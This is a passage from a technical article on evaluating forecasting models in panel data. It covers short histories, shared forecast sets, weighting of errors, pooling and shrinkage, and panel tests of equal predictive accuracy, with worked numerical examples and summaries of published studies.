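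In monthly data, 144 observations cover 12 years, so most monthly panels have histories in the range where the statistical methods were more accurate. But Cerqueira and colleagues fitted every model to one series at a time, and a global model might overtake the statistical methods with much shorter histories. The shortest training sets also put the machine-learning methods at a disadvantage, because these methods used ten past values as predictors and 18 observations leave only eight training pairs. For forecasts of the next 18 values at once, the machine-learning methods caught up with the statistical methods as the training sets grew but did not overtake them.

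### When a short history is unfair

If every model has to forecast E from the same 12 months of data, the short history is part of the task. Anyone forecasting E in month 37 would have had only those 12 months, so a regression that needs 30 months to become useful should score poorly. Correcting its score for the short history would make the regression look more useful for new products than it is.

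The comparison is unfair if the models had access to different data or the tester scored them on different forecasts. Ahmed gives a good rule for the data: models may summarise the available information in different ways, but none may receive records that another could not have had on that date. Under this rule, it is fair to compare a global model trained on all six products with a local model trained only on E, since the local model excludes the other products by design. It would be unfair to give one model sales since month 1 and another an extract that starts in month 25.

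Models often end up forecasting different sets of cases by accident. Some need two full years of data, some crash on short series, and some produce no forecast when uncertainty is high. If the tester then averages each model's errors over only the forecasts it produced, a model that skips the hardest cases gets an advantage.

For example, suppose a local model needs 24 months of history, so it makes only 126 of the panel's 180 forecasts, with an average squared error of 110. A global model makes all 180. Its average squared error is 100 on the same 126 forecasts and 200 on the other 54, or 130 overall. The local model appears more accurate if we compare 110 with 130, although the global model had the lower average error on the 126 forecasts that both made.

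### Shared forecast sets

The solution is to compare the models on a shared forecast set, the entity-month pairs for which every model produced a forecast. In the example, this gives 100 against 110 in favour of the global model. Ahmed's protocol uses identical origins for all methods, compares errors only on shared targets, and reports the excluded origins, the missing outcomes and the number of forecasts left.

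Adding a model that needs a longer history shrinks the shared set. A model that needs 36 months, for example, would cut the set from 126 forecasts to 66 and remove E altogether. Since the remaining forecasts come from longer histories, the ranking of the other models could also change. The tester could instead compare the models two at a time, each pair on its own shared set, but then the results may be circular, with one model beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first.

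Exclusions should be reported because they can be informative. A table of exclusions by model, product, length of history and reason would show whether a model left out the 54 forecasts with short histories or crashed in the three months when sales collapsed. Crashing in those months is a weakness of the model, and comparing models only on the shared set of forecasts hides it.

Another option is to give every model a fallback. If a shop needs a forecast for every product and its main model produces none for some of them, it would use something simple, such as last month's sales. The tester can fill the gaps in the same way and score all 180 forecasts. This measures the model and its fallback together, which is often what the user will run. The fallback has to be chosen in advance and be the same for all models, since otherwise a poor model may score well because of a good fallback. It is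 best to report results on both the shared set, to compare the models' accuracy where both can forecast, and the full set, to compare how well they would serve the shop.

Using a shared test set doesn't make the errors of different entities comparable in size. A product that sells 10,000 units a month can dominate the average squared error of a panel in which the others sell 100. Ahmed recommends dividing each series' errors by the typical error of a naive forecast in a development period before the test, and then averaging across series. This works for an established product, but a new product has no development period. Its errors have to be scaled using a few early months, which may be unrepresentative, or data from similar products.

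### Giving every forecast the same history

A fixed-length window keeps the amount of training data constant. If every forecast uses the latest 24 months and the tester excludes products with shorter histories, estimation error no longer shrinks as the backtest moves forward.

With a fixed training window, the result applies only to that window length. In the regression example, a 24-month window gives the regression an expected error of 1.77 at every origin, compared with 1.56 for the plain average. A shop with five years of data that relied on this result would reject a regression that could have reduced its squared error by about a fifth.

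The tester can also cut all histories to the length of the shortest one at each origin. At origin 59, E has 35 months, so A, C and D would each keep only their latest 35 months, and A would lose 24. As the main test, this wastes data and measures accuracy under a restriction no forecaster would choose.

Cutting histories is more useful as an experiment. The tester could forecast A's sales for months 49 to 60 three times, using the latest 12, 24 and 36 months of A's data. The product and the target months stay the same, so any difference in error must come from the length of the history or the age of the data. If A's error with 12 months is as large as E's was, E's short history probably explains its poor result. If A's error stays small, E is probably harder to predict, or its test months were more difficult. The experiment can't show how a model would handle a real launch, because A's latest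 12 months contain no launch.

Reporting errors by length of history keeps all the data and requires no extra fits. In the regression example, separate averages for histories of 24 to 29 months and of 30 months or more would show that the best method differs between the two groups. However, each group contains fewer forecasts than the full set. The groups also contain different products and months, so an apparent change in the best method may have a cause other than length of history. The cutting experiment can check this.

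### Weighting the early errors

Instead of discarding early forecasts, the tester can count them less. Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite sample weighting of recursive forecast errors*, start scoring as soon as there is enough data to estimate the largest model, and weight each squared error by the precision of its forecast. For model $m$, let $e_{m,t+1}$ be the forecast error and $f_{m,t+1} = 1+x_{t+1}'(X'X)^{-1}x_{t+1}$ the variance factor derived above. The score is

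$$\text{GMSE}_m = \frac{\sum_{t=k}^{T-1} e_{m,t+1}^2/f_{m,t+1}}{\sum_{t=k}^{T-1} 1/f_{m,t+1}},$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters in the largest model. With equal weights, it reduces to the ordinary mean squared error.

Brooks and colleagues also tried weights based on the model's fit up to each origin, and simpler weights that depend only on $t$. One of these grows with $1+\log t$. For another, the printed formula is $1/(1+1/t)$, but the text describes the weight as linear in $t$. The simulations probably used the formula, because it gives almost equal weights to all but the earliest forecasts, and the results were nearly the same as with equal weights.

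The simulations compared six models: a random walk with drift, an autoregression with four lags, three regressions on outside variables, and a mean that shifts halfway through the sample. Brooks and colleagues generated data from each model in turn, fitted all six, made one-step forecasts, and recorded how often the true model had the lowest score in 10,000 repetitions. They compared their method with a common convention of training on the first two-thirds of the data and scoring only the last third. The table averages their results over the six true models.

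| Observations | Last third only, equal weights | Early start, equal weights | Early start, weights $1/f$ | Early start, weights $1+\log t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 38% | 70% | 69% | 71% |
| 25 | 66% | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| 50 | 82% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 92% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

Almost all the improvement comes from starting early, and the weights add at most about one percentage point. Brooks and colleagues reach the same conclusion and say that weighting matters only for samples smaller than about 100.

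The autoregression is an exception. With 25 observations, scoring only the last third identified it 96% of the time, compared with 81% for an early start with equal weights. In most of the failures, the random walk ranked first. This is the ranking reversal again, because the autoregression has five parameters to estimate and forecasts badly at first. Logarithmic weights raised the success rate to 88%, so they do help when the true model needs more data than its rivals.

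In monthly exchange rate data from the 1970s and early 1980s, the random walk had the lowest error for all three currencies under every weighting scheme.

Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that the weighting is optimal, and call it "somewhat ad hoc". It follows from their algebra that if scoring starts as soon as a model has enough data to be estimated, the numerator equals the sum of squared errors from fitting that model to the full sample. The score is then a measure of fit divided by a number that is smaller for models with imprecise forecasts. This penalises complex models, but the score reflects past forecasting performance less directly than it appears to.

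The weights also differ between models, which can distort a comparison. Suppose the tester scores product A from origin 12 in the regression example. With equal weights, the expected score is 1.93 for the regression and 1.55 for the plain average. If each error is weighted in inverse proportion to its expected size, the scores are 1.56 and 1.55. The gap nearly closes because the regression's worst months get much less weight. Its first forecast counts for 11% as much as its last, compared with 94% for the plain average. A tester who wants weights should therefore apply the same ones to every model.

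A more basic objection to giving short histories less weight is that the resulting score may not reflect the forecasts that will be needed in future. Once product A has 60 months of sales, nobody will forecast it from 12 months again, but new entities with short histories keep entering a panel. If the weights were proportional to months of history, the 54 forecasts in the six-product panel made from less than 24 months of data would carry 12.5% of the weight, although they make up 30% of the forecasts. These forecasts may matter most to a shop that launches products every season.

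The weights should instead match the mix of histories the forecaster expects to face. If about 70% of next year's forecasts will be for products with around 24 months of history and the rest for products with 60 months, the expected errors in the regression example are 1.60 for the regression and 1.55 for the plain average. A shop with mostly older products would choose the regression. Using the model with the lower error for each length of history would be better still, provided the tester chooses the switching point on earlier data.

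### When pooling makes up for a short history

Data from other entities may improve a forecast made from 12 months of data, which reweighting errors does not do. Pooling means estimating some or all of a model's parameters from several entities' data together. It reduces estimation error but introduces bias if the entities differ.

Take a forecast of each product's average sales. Let $\sigma^2$ be the monthly noise variance and $\omega^2$ the variance of the products' true averages around the overall average. The product's own average has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2(1+1/t)$. In a large panel, the overall average has an expected squared error of about $\sigma^2+\omega^2$. Pooling therefore wins as long as

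$$t < \frac{\sigma^2}{\omega^2}.$$

A compromise is to combine the two averages, with a weight of $t\omega^2/(t\omega^2+\sigma^2)$ on the product's own. This is called shrinkage, and it relies more on a product's own data as its history grows. With $\sigma^2=100$ and $\omega^2=5$, the expected squared errors are:

| Months of history | Own average | Overall average | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
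| 6 | 116.7 | 105.0 | 103.8 |
| 12 | 108.3 | 105.0 | 103.1 |
| 24 | 104.2 | 105.0 | 102.3 |
| 60 | 101.7 | 105.0 | 101.3 |

These figures assume that the forecaster knows both variances. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate them from the panel, which is difficult with six products and easier with several hundred.

Pesaran and colleagues derive the same trade-off for general linear models. Separate estimation adds an error proportional to $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the history, while pooling adds one that depends on how much the parameters differ and never disappears. They simulated panels of 100 series and compared each method with separate models. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the method had a lower squared error than separate estimation. The table covers forecasts made when the predictors were one standard deviation from their averages.

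| Method and differences between series | 20 periods | 50 periods | 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, only intercepts differ | 0.744 | 0.997 | 1.065 |
| Pooled, slopes also differ widely | 1.049 | 1.455 | 1.572 |
| Shrinkage, only intercepts differ | 0.804 | 0.945 | 0.979 |
| Shrinkage, slopes also differ widely | 0.881 | 0.977 | 0.995 |

Full pooling helped a lot when the series were similar and had 20 periods, but did badly when histories were long and slopes differed. Empirical Bayes shrinkage, which estimates the amount of shrinkage from the panel, was never worse on average than separate estimation. When the predictors were at their averages, full pooling performed best at 20 periods in every setting.

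Bank data show how the benefit changes with the length of the history. *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models* (Liu, Moon and Schorfheide, 2017) forecasts the annual revenue of roughly 460 to 725 US bank holding companies as a percentage of their assets, using between 3 and 11 years of data. Each model predicted next year's revenue from this year's. The table shows mean squared errors.

| Years of training data | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
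|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intercept for all banks | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| A separate intercept for each bank | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Separate intercepts with shrinkage | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Forecast origins | 2005–2013 | 2007–2013 | 2009–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2013 |

With three years of data, the pooled model's squared error was 21% lower than that of the model with separate intercepts, but with 11 years it was only 6% lower. Comparisons within a column are fair because all the models forecast the same banks in the same years.

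Comparisons along a row of the table are not fair, because each training length was scored on a different set of years. The pooled model's error fell from 0.71 with three years of data to 0.45 with 11, but most of the fall probably reflects easier years. The three-year results include the financial crisis, while the 11-year result comes from a single origin in 2013. With the training length held at five years, the pooled model's error was 0.91 at the 2007 origin and 0.48 at the 2012 origin. Even with three years of data, the model had well over a thousand observations for its two coefficients, so it can't have had much estimation error for more data to reduce. The banks may also differ, since a longer window admits only banks with longer records. Scoring every window length on the same banks at the 2013 origin would have removed both problems, but the comparison would have relied on one year.

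Pooling can lower the average error without improving forecasts for most entities. In Pesaran and colleagues' consumer-price backtest, full pooling reduced the average squared error by 12% compared with separate models, but was more accurate for only 44% of the price series. Shrinkage reduced the average squared error by 11% and was more accurate for 98% of the series. For house prices, full pooling was more accurate in 61% of metropolitan areas and shrinkage in 94%. A tester comparing local and global models should therefore report the share of entities for which each is more accurate. These results suggest that shrinkage is the safer choice when nobody knows how similar the entities are.

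If the entities fall into groups, pooling within each group may work better than pooling everything. The groups may be known, such as toys and garden chairs, or estimated by the model. Zhang (2020), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data*, estimated the number of groups and their members jointly with the other parameters, and forecast firms' investment rates more accurately than standard panel models did. Short histories make such groups hard to identify, so known categories are often a better starting point. In a backtest, estimated groups should be re-estimated every month, like anything else learned from the data.

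Pooling doesn't make early and late forecasts fully comparable. In the six-product panel, a global model has 78 monthly observations at origin 24 and 253 at origin 59, so its estimation error also shrinks as the backtest proceeds. The tester should report the model's errors by the size of the whole training set as well as by the length of each product's own history.

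## Deciding whether one model is better

A finished backtest has one row per forecast. To compare two models, the tester averages the loss differential, one model's loss minus the other's, over their shared forecast set. The conclusion depends on how the tester computes that average and how much it could vary by chance.

### Which average to use

With an individual start and a minimum history of 24 months, the six-product panel gives 126 scored forecasts. The tester can give equal weight to every forecast, every product or every month. Each product's share of the total weight is then:

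| Product | Forecasts | Equal forecasts | Equal products | Equal months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 28.6% | 20% | 30.6% |
| B | 24 | 19.0% | 20% | 22.2% |
| C | 30 | 23.8% | 20% | 22.2% |
| D | 24 | 19.0% | 20% | 16.7% |
| E | 12 | 9.5% | 20% | 8.3% |

Suppose a local model has an average loss of 100 on products A to D and 160 on E, which has the shortest history. A global model has an average loss of 110 on every product.

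| Average | Local model | Global model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal forecasts | 105.7 | 110 |
| Equal products | 112 | 110 |
| Equal months | 105 | 110 |

The global model is better only if every product counts equally, because product E then has a fifth of the weight instead of less than a tenth.

Weighting months equally can also change which model has the lower average loss. Suppose the local model's loss is always 100, while the global model's is 135 in months 25 to 30, when it has little training data, and 95 afterwards. Those six months contain 12 of the 126 forecasts but make up a sixth of the test period. The global model's average loss is therefore 98.8 if each forecast has equal weight and 101.7 if each month does.

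The right weighting depends on the use. A shop that loses money on every forecasting mistake should weight forecasts equally. A tester who wants to know how a method performs on a typical product should weight products equally, or months equally if the interest is in a typical month. The tester should decide before seeing the losses, since picking the most favourable average is much like picking the most favourable start date. In a complete panel, where every entity has a forecast every month, the three averages are the same.

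### Putting errors on a common scale

Equal weights don't help much if products with large sales still dominate the average. Ahmed's remedy, dividing by the typical error of the naive forecast, can be updated at every origin:

$$q_{i,t+1} = \frac{e_{i,t+1}^2}{\frac{1}{h-1}\sum_{s=t-h+2}^{t}\left(y_{i,s}-y_{i,s-1}\right)^2},$$

where $h$ is the number of months of history at origin $t$. For example, suppose the denominator is 10,000 for a large product and 100 for a small one. The local model's average squared errors are 8,000 and 90, and the global model's are 8,400 and 60. Without scaling, the local model wins by 4,045 to 4,230. With scaling, the global model wins by 0.72 to 0.85.

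The sum stops at the origin so that a product's weight in the average depends only on what was known then. If the sum included later months, a product whose sales collapsed during the test would get a larger denominator. Both models' errors on that product would shrink by the same factor, but the product would count for less in the average.

In *Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters*, Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues (2026) forecast the monthly returns of 86 currencies against the US dollar and scaled the errors using only past data. At each origin, they subtracted the mean of the currency's latest 60 returns and divided by their standard deviation. They excluded currencies that had been almost constant for 60 months, because that standard deviation would have been close to zero. They also capped returns at five standard deviations, which limited the penalty for missing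 a huge devaluation.

Even so, one currency dominated one of the comparisons, which set a forecast of no change in the exchange rate against a benchmark AR(1) model that predicts each return from the previous one and a constant. The no-change forecast was slightly more accurate for 68 of the 86 currencies, with an average loss 0.036 lower, but for Nicaragua its loss was 17.9 higher. The published group averages imply that its loss was about 0.30 higher over the whole panel, and that Nicaragua accounts for roughly 70% of that difference.

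The scaling probably contributed. A currency that loses value at an almost constant rate has a tiny standard deviation, so a forecast that ignores the steady fall misses by several standard deviations every month. Before concluding that one model is better, the tester should check the average differential for each entity and how much the result changes when the most extreme entity is left out.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

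Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test of equal accuracy in 1995. It works directly on the loss differentials of a single series, so it applies to any loss function and to forecasts from any source, including human judgment. With $P$ forecasts and an average differential $\bar d$, the statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/P}}, \qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\hat\gamma_j.$$

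Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials, $\hat\gamma_j$ is their covariance with the differentials $j$ months earlier, and the weights $w_j$ decline with $j$. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, $DM$ roughly follows a standard normal distribution in long samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose 36 monthly differentials average 5, with a standard deviation of 20. If they are uncorrelated over time, $DM$ is $5/(20/6) = 1.5$, which isn't significant. If each month has a correlation of 0.3 with the one before, and the correlation decays geometrically, the variance $V$ is 1.86 times as large and the statistic falls to 1.1.

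A good model's one-month-ahead forecast errors should have little correlation over time, but a model that adapts slowly to a shift can be wrong in the same direction for months. The differences between its losses and a benchmark's can then be correlated too. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) finds that the Diebold-Mariano test loses power as this correlation grows, which makes it harder to show that a model beats a worse benchmark. Past a certain threshold, the test has no power and rejects equal accuracy even when it holds. The loss differences are therefore worth plotting over time before testing them.

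### Why a panel holds less evidence than its row count

It is tempting to apply the same formula to all the rows of a panel at once. But entities share shocks, so their loss differentials in a given month are often correlated. If $N$ differentials each have variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, their average has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{N}\left[1+(N-1)r\right].$$

For 100 products and $r = 0.2$, the term in brackets is 20.8. If the months are independent, 3,600 forecasts over 36 months carry as much information as about 173 independent ones. The table gives the equivalent number for other panels, also over 36 months.

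| Products | Forecasts | $r = 0.05$ | $r = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | 248 | 129 |
| 100 | 3,600 | 605 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 36,000 | 707 | 179 |

Adding products cannot raise the figure above $36/r$, which is 180 when $r = 0.2$; exceeding this limit requires more months.

Treating the 3,600 rows as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of 4.6. If the two models were equally good, a test at the 5% level would then show a significant difference about 67% of the time.

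The relevant correlation is between loss differentials, not between sales. A shock that increases both models' losses equally has no effect on the differential. With squared loss, however, the differential between forecasts $f_1$ and $f_2$ is

$$(y-f_1)^2-(y-f_2)^2 = (f_2-f_1)(2y-f_1-f_2),$$

so an unexpected rise of $c$ in sales changes it by $2c(f_2-f_1)$. If the global model's forecasts are 2 units above the local model's for every product, a month in which all sales rise by 10 moves every differential by 40 in the global model's favour. It would look like 100 separate successes, but the global model was right about one thing, once.

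### Testing months instead of rows

The simplest remedy is to average the differentials within each month and apply the Diebold-Mariano test to the monthly averages. This allows for any correlation between products in the same month, because that correlation affects how much the averages vary from month to month.

Monthly averages weight months equally. To test an average that weights forecasts or products equally instead, the tester can multiply each differential by its weight, sum the results within each month, and test the 36 monthly totals. In the six-product panel, each of E's differentials has a weight of $1/126$ if forecasts are weighted equally and $1/60$ if products are.

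Another option is to resample whole months:

1. Draw 36 months at random with replacement, keeping all the products in each month together.
2. Calculate the chosen average of the loss differentials.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If the range excludes zero, the difference is significant at about the 5% level. When differentials are correlated over time, the tester should draw blocks of several consecutive months instead of single months.

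Both methods work poorly when there are few months. With 12 monthly averages, the critical value from Student's t-distribution is 2.20 instead of 1.96, and even that is valid only if the averages are roughly normal. Resampling doesn't solve the problem, because 12 months that include one recession are too few to estimate how often recessions happen.

The early months are noisier because they average over fewer products. With $r = 0.2$, an average over two products has variance $0.6s^2$, compared with $0.4s^2$ for four. The mix of products also affects the average. If the global model is much better for E and about equal for the rest, the monthly average jumps when E enters in month 49, although neither model has changed. The test therefore measures average accuracy over whichever products were present each month. Running it again on only the products present throughout would show how much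 the mix matters, but in this panel that would leave only A.

### Ideal parameters or methods as estimated

What a significant result means depends on how the test defines equal accuracy. West (1996) tests whether two models would be equally accurate at their ideal parameters, the values they would reach with unlimited data, so the test has to correct for estimation error. Clark and McCracken developed tests of this kind for nested models. Giacomini and White (2006) instead compare forecasting methods as people use them, with the estimation error included.

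A model can beat a benchmark at its ideal parameter value but lose to it when the parameter is estimated. Suppose the outcome has a true mean $\beta$ of 1 and a noise variance of 100. A benchmark that always forecasts zero has an expected squared error of 101. A model that forecasts the mean has an expected squared error of 100 if it uses the true mean, but 104.2 if it uses the average of the last 24 months. A researcher who wants to know whether the mean differs from zero needs the comparison based on the true mean, while a shop choosing next month's forecast needs the one based on the 24-month average.

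The models in this example are nested, because the benchmark is the model with $\beta$ set to zero. If $\beta$ is zero, the two forecasts are identical at the ideal parameters, so every loss differential is zero. In a backtest, the forecasts differ only because of estimation error. As the training data grow, both the average differential and its standard error shrink towards zero, and their ratio does not follow a normal distribution, so tests of nested models need special critical values.

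Giacomini and White avoid this by fixing the length of the training window, so estimation error never disappears. They also test a different null hypothesis, that the two methods are equally accurate when estimation error is included. In the example, this holds when $\beta^2 = 100/24$, or when $\beta$ is about 2, because the accuracy gained from the extra parameter then equals the error added by estimating it.

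An expanding window doesn't fit this approach, because the method keeps improving. With $\beta = 2$, the benchmark is better by 0.2 at origin 24, but the model is better by 2.3 at origin 59, so the average over the test period doesn't describe any single method. Akgün and colleagues exclude expanding windows for a related reason. The test would need corrections that depend on the relative lengths of the training and test periods.

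A fixed-length window may not stop a global model's estimation error from shrinking as the panel grows. With a 24-month window, a model for the six products has 78 monthly observations at origin 24 and 120 at origin 48.

Most monthly backtests use expanding windows, which makes the Diebold-Mariano test an approximation. The approximation is probably reasonable for two quite different models whose training data grow only slightly during the backtest, and poor for nested models with short histories. Repeating the comparison with a fixed-length window is a useful check, although it tests the models with less data than the shop would use in practice.

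### Tests designed for panels

*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2024) develops tests for two hypotheses. The first is that two forecasters are equally accurate on average over all entities and periods, and the second is that they are equally accurate within each of several groups chosen in advance. If the global model is better by 10 for toys and worse by 10 for garden chairs, the overall average difference is zero even though the forecasters differ in both groups.

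Their most general overall test allows any correlation between entities and is equivalent to the Diebold-Mariano test on the averages for each period. It needs many periods, and any correlation over time must be weak. For short test periods, they also offer a version that uses Student's t-distribution. This version requires differentials that are uncorrelated over time and, if entities share common shocks, normally distributed. In simulations with 10 to 100 periods, it had almost exactly the intended rate of false positives, even when some errors were not normal.

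Allowing for any correlation between entities makes a test somewhat less likely to detect a real difference. In a simulation with 10 entities, 100 periods and correlation only between neighbours, a test that did this detected a real difference 63.5% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a test that used the known distances between entities. With common shocks, however, the distance-based test gave far too many false positives, regardless of the size of the panel.

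Akgun and colleagues compared OECD and International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts of yearly growth in 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The average difference in squared error was 0.009, and neither the overall test nor the group test showed a significant difference. When they tested each country separately, four had a significant difference at the 10% level, but chance alone would produce about three.

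The formulas assume a forecast for every entity in every period, and the OECD-IMF data are complete. The general overall test can still be calculated with missing rows, since it needs only an average for each period, but the published proofs and simulations don't cover that case.

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, propose the same overall test and note that their analysis extends to unbalanced panels. They also divide the test period into blocks, average the differentials in each block, and apply an ordinary t-test to the block averages. This avoids estimating correlations over time. The t-test requires the block averages to be approximately normal and independent, which is more plausible when the blocks are long.

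For example, the 36 test months of the six-product panel make six blocks of six months. Suppose the average differentials are 6, −2, 9, 4, 1 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their standard error is 1.61, so the t-statistic is 2.48. With six blocks, the critical value at the 5% level is 2.57, so the result just misses significance. When blocks have different variances, the test tends to reject too rarely rather than too often, which is useful when the number of products changes.

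Qu and colleagues simulated panels of 50 or 100 entities in which both forecasters were equally accurate. The table shows approximate rates of false positives for tests at the 5% level, mostly with 50 periods. (The range for the test that assumes independent entities covers longer panels too.)

| Simulated forecast errors | Test assuming independent entities | Test on period averages | t-test on time blocks |
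|---|---|---|---|
| Independent entities, moderate correlation over time | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Independent entities, high correlation over time | 25% | 25% | 5% |
| Common shocks, no correlation over time | 45–80% | 6–7% | 5% |

Averaging by period therefore handles common shocks but not persistent errors. The time-block test handled both and had about as much power as the other reliable tests. It seems the best default for a monthly panel with a few years of test data.

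The group tests are less reliable. With 50 periods, moderate correlation over time and five or ten groups, Akgun and colleagues' most general group test gave false positives 25% to 57% of the time. Under common shocks, Qu and colleagues' group test gave false positives 50% to 80% of the time, unless they first removed the correlation between groups. Their test also uses the average over groups. Akgun and colleagues point out that it can therefore miss differences that cancel out, such as those for toys and garden chairs. With only a few years of monthly data, two or three broad groups are probably the limit.

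Qu and colleagues compared IMF forecasts for 1990 to 2019 with private forecasts collected by the firm Consensus Economics. The data cover about 85 countries, some of which enter later than others. For economic growth, the two sets of forecasts did not differ significantly in average accuracy at any of four horizons. The IMF's forecasts of current-year inflation were significantly more accurate, mostly because of less developed economies.

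They also compared the IMF's forecasts for the following year with an AR(1) model estimated on an expanding window. For growth, the IMF's autumn forecasts were significantly better ($t = 2.45$), even though the AR(1) model used the previous year's outcome before it would have been published.

Qu and colleagues also ran a test across three periods, which gives weaker evidence than its p-values suggest. They divided the years into blocks before, during and after the 2008 financial crisis, reversed the signs of the block averages in every combination, and counted how often the total became larger than the actual one. They report p-values below 0.01 for growth against the AR(1) model and call this very strong evidence. But with three blocks, their formula gives a p-value of zero whenever all three averages have the same sign. If the forecasts are equally good and the averages are independent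 and symmetric around zero, that happens a quarter of the time.

### Groups found in the data

Often nobody knows in advance which model forecasts better for which entities. One could group the entities by their average loss differentials and then test the groups, but this uses the same data twice. Even if all the true differences are zero, some entities will have positive averages by luck and others negative ones, so grouping them by those averages guarantees a gap between the groups.

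*Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, an earlier version of the OECD-IMF study by Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), shows how this can happen. It found no significant difference when it divided the countries into G7 members and non-members. It then used k-means, a standard method for finding groups, to form two groups from the loss differentials, and every test on those groups was significant.

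Akgün and colleagues (2026) simulated 80 entities with no true differences, grouped them by k-means and tested the groups as if they had been known beforehand. The tests gave false positives 82% to 100% of the time, and more often when the test period was longer.

Their solution, first released in 2025, takes the grouping into account:

1. Group the entities by k-means and choose the number of groups with a formula that penalises extra ones.
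2. For each pair of groups, find every size of gap that would have led k-means to choose the same groups.
3. Calculate how likely a gap at least as large as the actual one is, considering only those sizes.
4. Combine the resulting p-values with the p-value of the overall test.

The test allows correlation between entities and over time. It assumes a fixed number of entities, many periods and models trained on a fixed-length window. In the simulations without true differences, it gave false positives 4.1% to 6.4% of the time.

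A simpler alternative is to form the groups on early months and test them on later ones. This also kept false positives close to 5% and was usually more powerful. In one setting with 200 periods and moderate differences that cancelled out overall, it detected the differences 88.8% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the main new test. A better estimate of the correlations narrowed such gaps considerably. But splitting the months fails if relative accuracy changes during the evaluation. When simulated differences reversed halfway through and averaged zero, it rejected equal accuracy up to 94.9% of the time because it tested only the later months.

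The exchange-rate application compared 13 methods with the AR(1) benchmark over 238 months. Treating the estimated groups as known gave a significant result for all 13. The overall test was significant for nine, and the new test agreed with it almost exactly, so most of the apparent group differences were differences in overall accuracy. The exception was the no-change forecast, whose results differed significantly between groups when the better estimate of the correlations was used. This supports the earlier finding that a few closely managed currencies determined the average.

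This test doesn't allow missing entity-months. Akgün and colleagues dropped every currency with missing data, as well as near-duplicates, such as currencies pegged to the same anchor. Dropping every product with missing months from the six-product panel would leave only A. A shop with hundreds of products could restrict the test to those on sale throughout, but it would learn nothing about launches or discontinued products.

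### An investment panel

Roshka (2026), in *Global Persistence, Local Residual Structure*, faced most of these choices in a quarterly panel of 93 series: 82 US firms, 7 macroeconomic indicators and 4 institutions such as central banks. Roshka used a pooled AR(1) model to make the basic forecast for every series, and examined whether to model the residuals with one common model or with separate models for groups of similar series, such as technology firms.

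The test covered the ten years from 2015 to 2024. Each year began with five years of training data, and Roshka re-estimated the models every quarter. This gave 3,720 forecasts per model. The panel was complete, so the results were the same whether forecasts, series or quarters were weighted equally.

$R^2$, the measure of accuracy, is one minus the ratio of the squared errors to the variation in the outcomes. Separate models raised it from 0.630 to 0.677. To judge whether the gain of 0.047 could be luck, Roshka resampled the ten test years rather than the 3,720 rows, which kept shocks within a year together. The confidence interval for the gain was 0.036 to 0.058, and the gain was positive in all ten years.

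Intervals from resampling tend to be too narrow in small samples, though, and ten years is a small sample. Here they should be about 18% narrower than intervals based on Student's t-distribution. In a separate comparison of 12 models against an AR(1) model fitted to each series, three had intervals that excluded zero even though their Diebold-Mariano p-values were between 0.068 and 0.109. The main result is too strong for this to matter, but the t-test is safer for borderline results.

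That comparison also shows why testing many models requires a correction. Six of the 12 models had p-values below 0.05. Roshka applied Holm's adjustment, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. Only three models remained significant, and one of those was worse than the benchmark. A boosted-tree model had the largest average gain, but it was not among the three because its advantage varied too much from year to year.

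In a placebo test of whether the choice of groups mattered, Roshka divided the series at random into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. The random groups had an average gain of −0.004, and the real groups did better by 7.8 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the groups reflect something real in these data. The test doesn't measure how much the gain would vary in other years, because every placebo used the same ten years.

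The scaling raises some doubts about the size of the gain. The denominator of $R^2$ measures variation around each series' mean in the test year, which nobody knew at the origin. Both models share the denominator, so it can't change which one wins. But Roshka reports a larger gain, 0.067, when the denominator uses the mean of the training data instead. Variation is smallest around a series' own test-year mean, so this change should have increased the denominator and reduced the gain. Either the formula or one of the figures is probably wrong. The average absolute error is easier to trust. It fell from 0.129 to 0.120, with an improvement in every year ($t = 7.93$).

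The panel included only firms with complete data from 2005 to 2025, so the result applies to surviving firms. It also depends on the data. The gain was 0.017 in a similar panel of European series, but in a panel of investment relative to revenue for 146 firms, separate models were no better than a common one.
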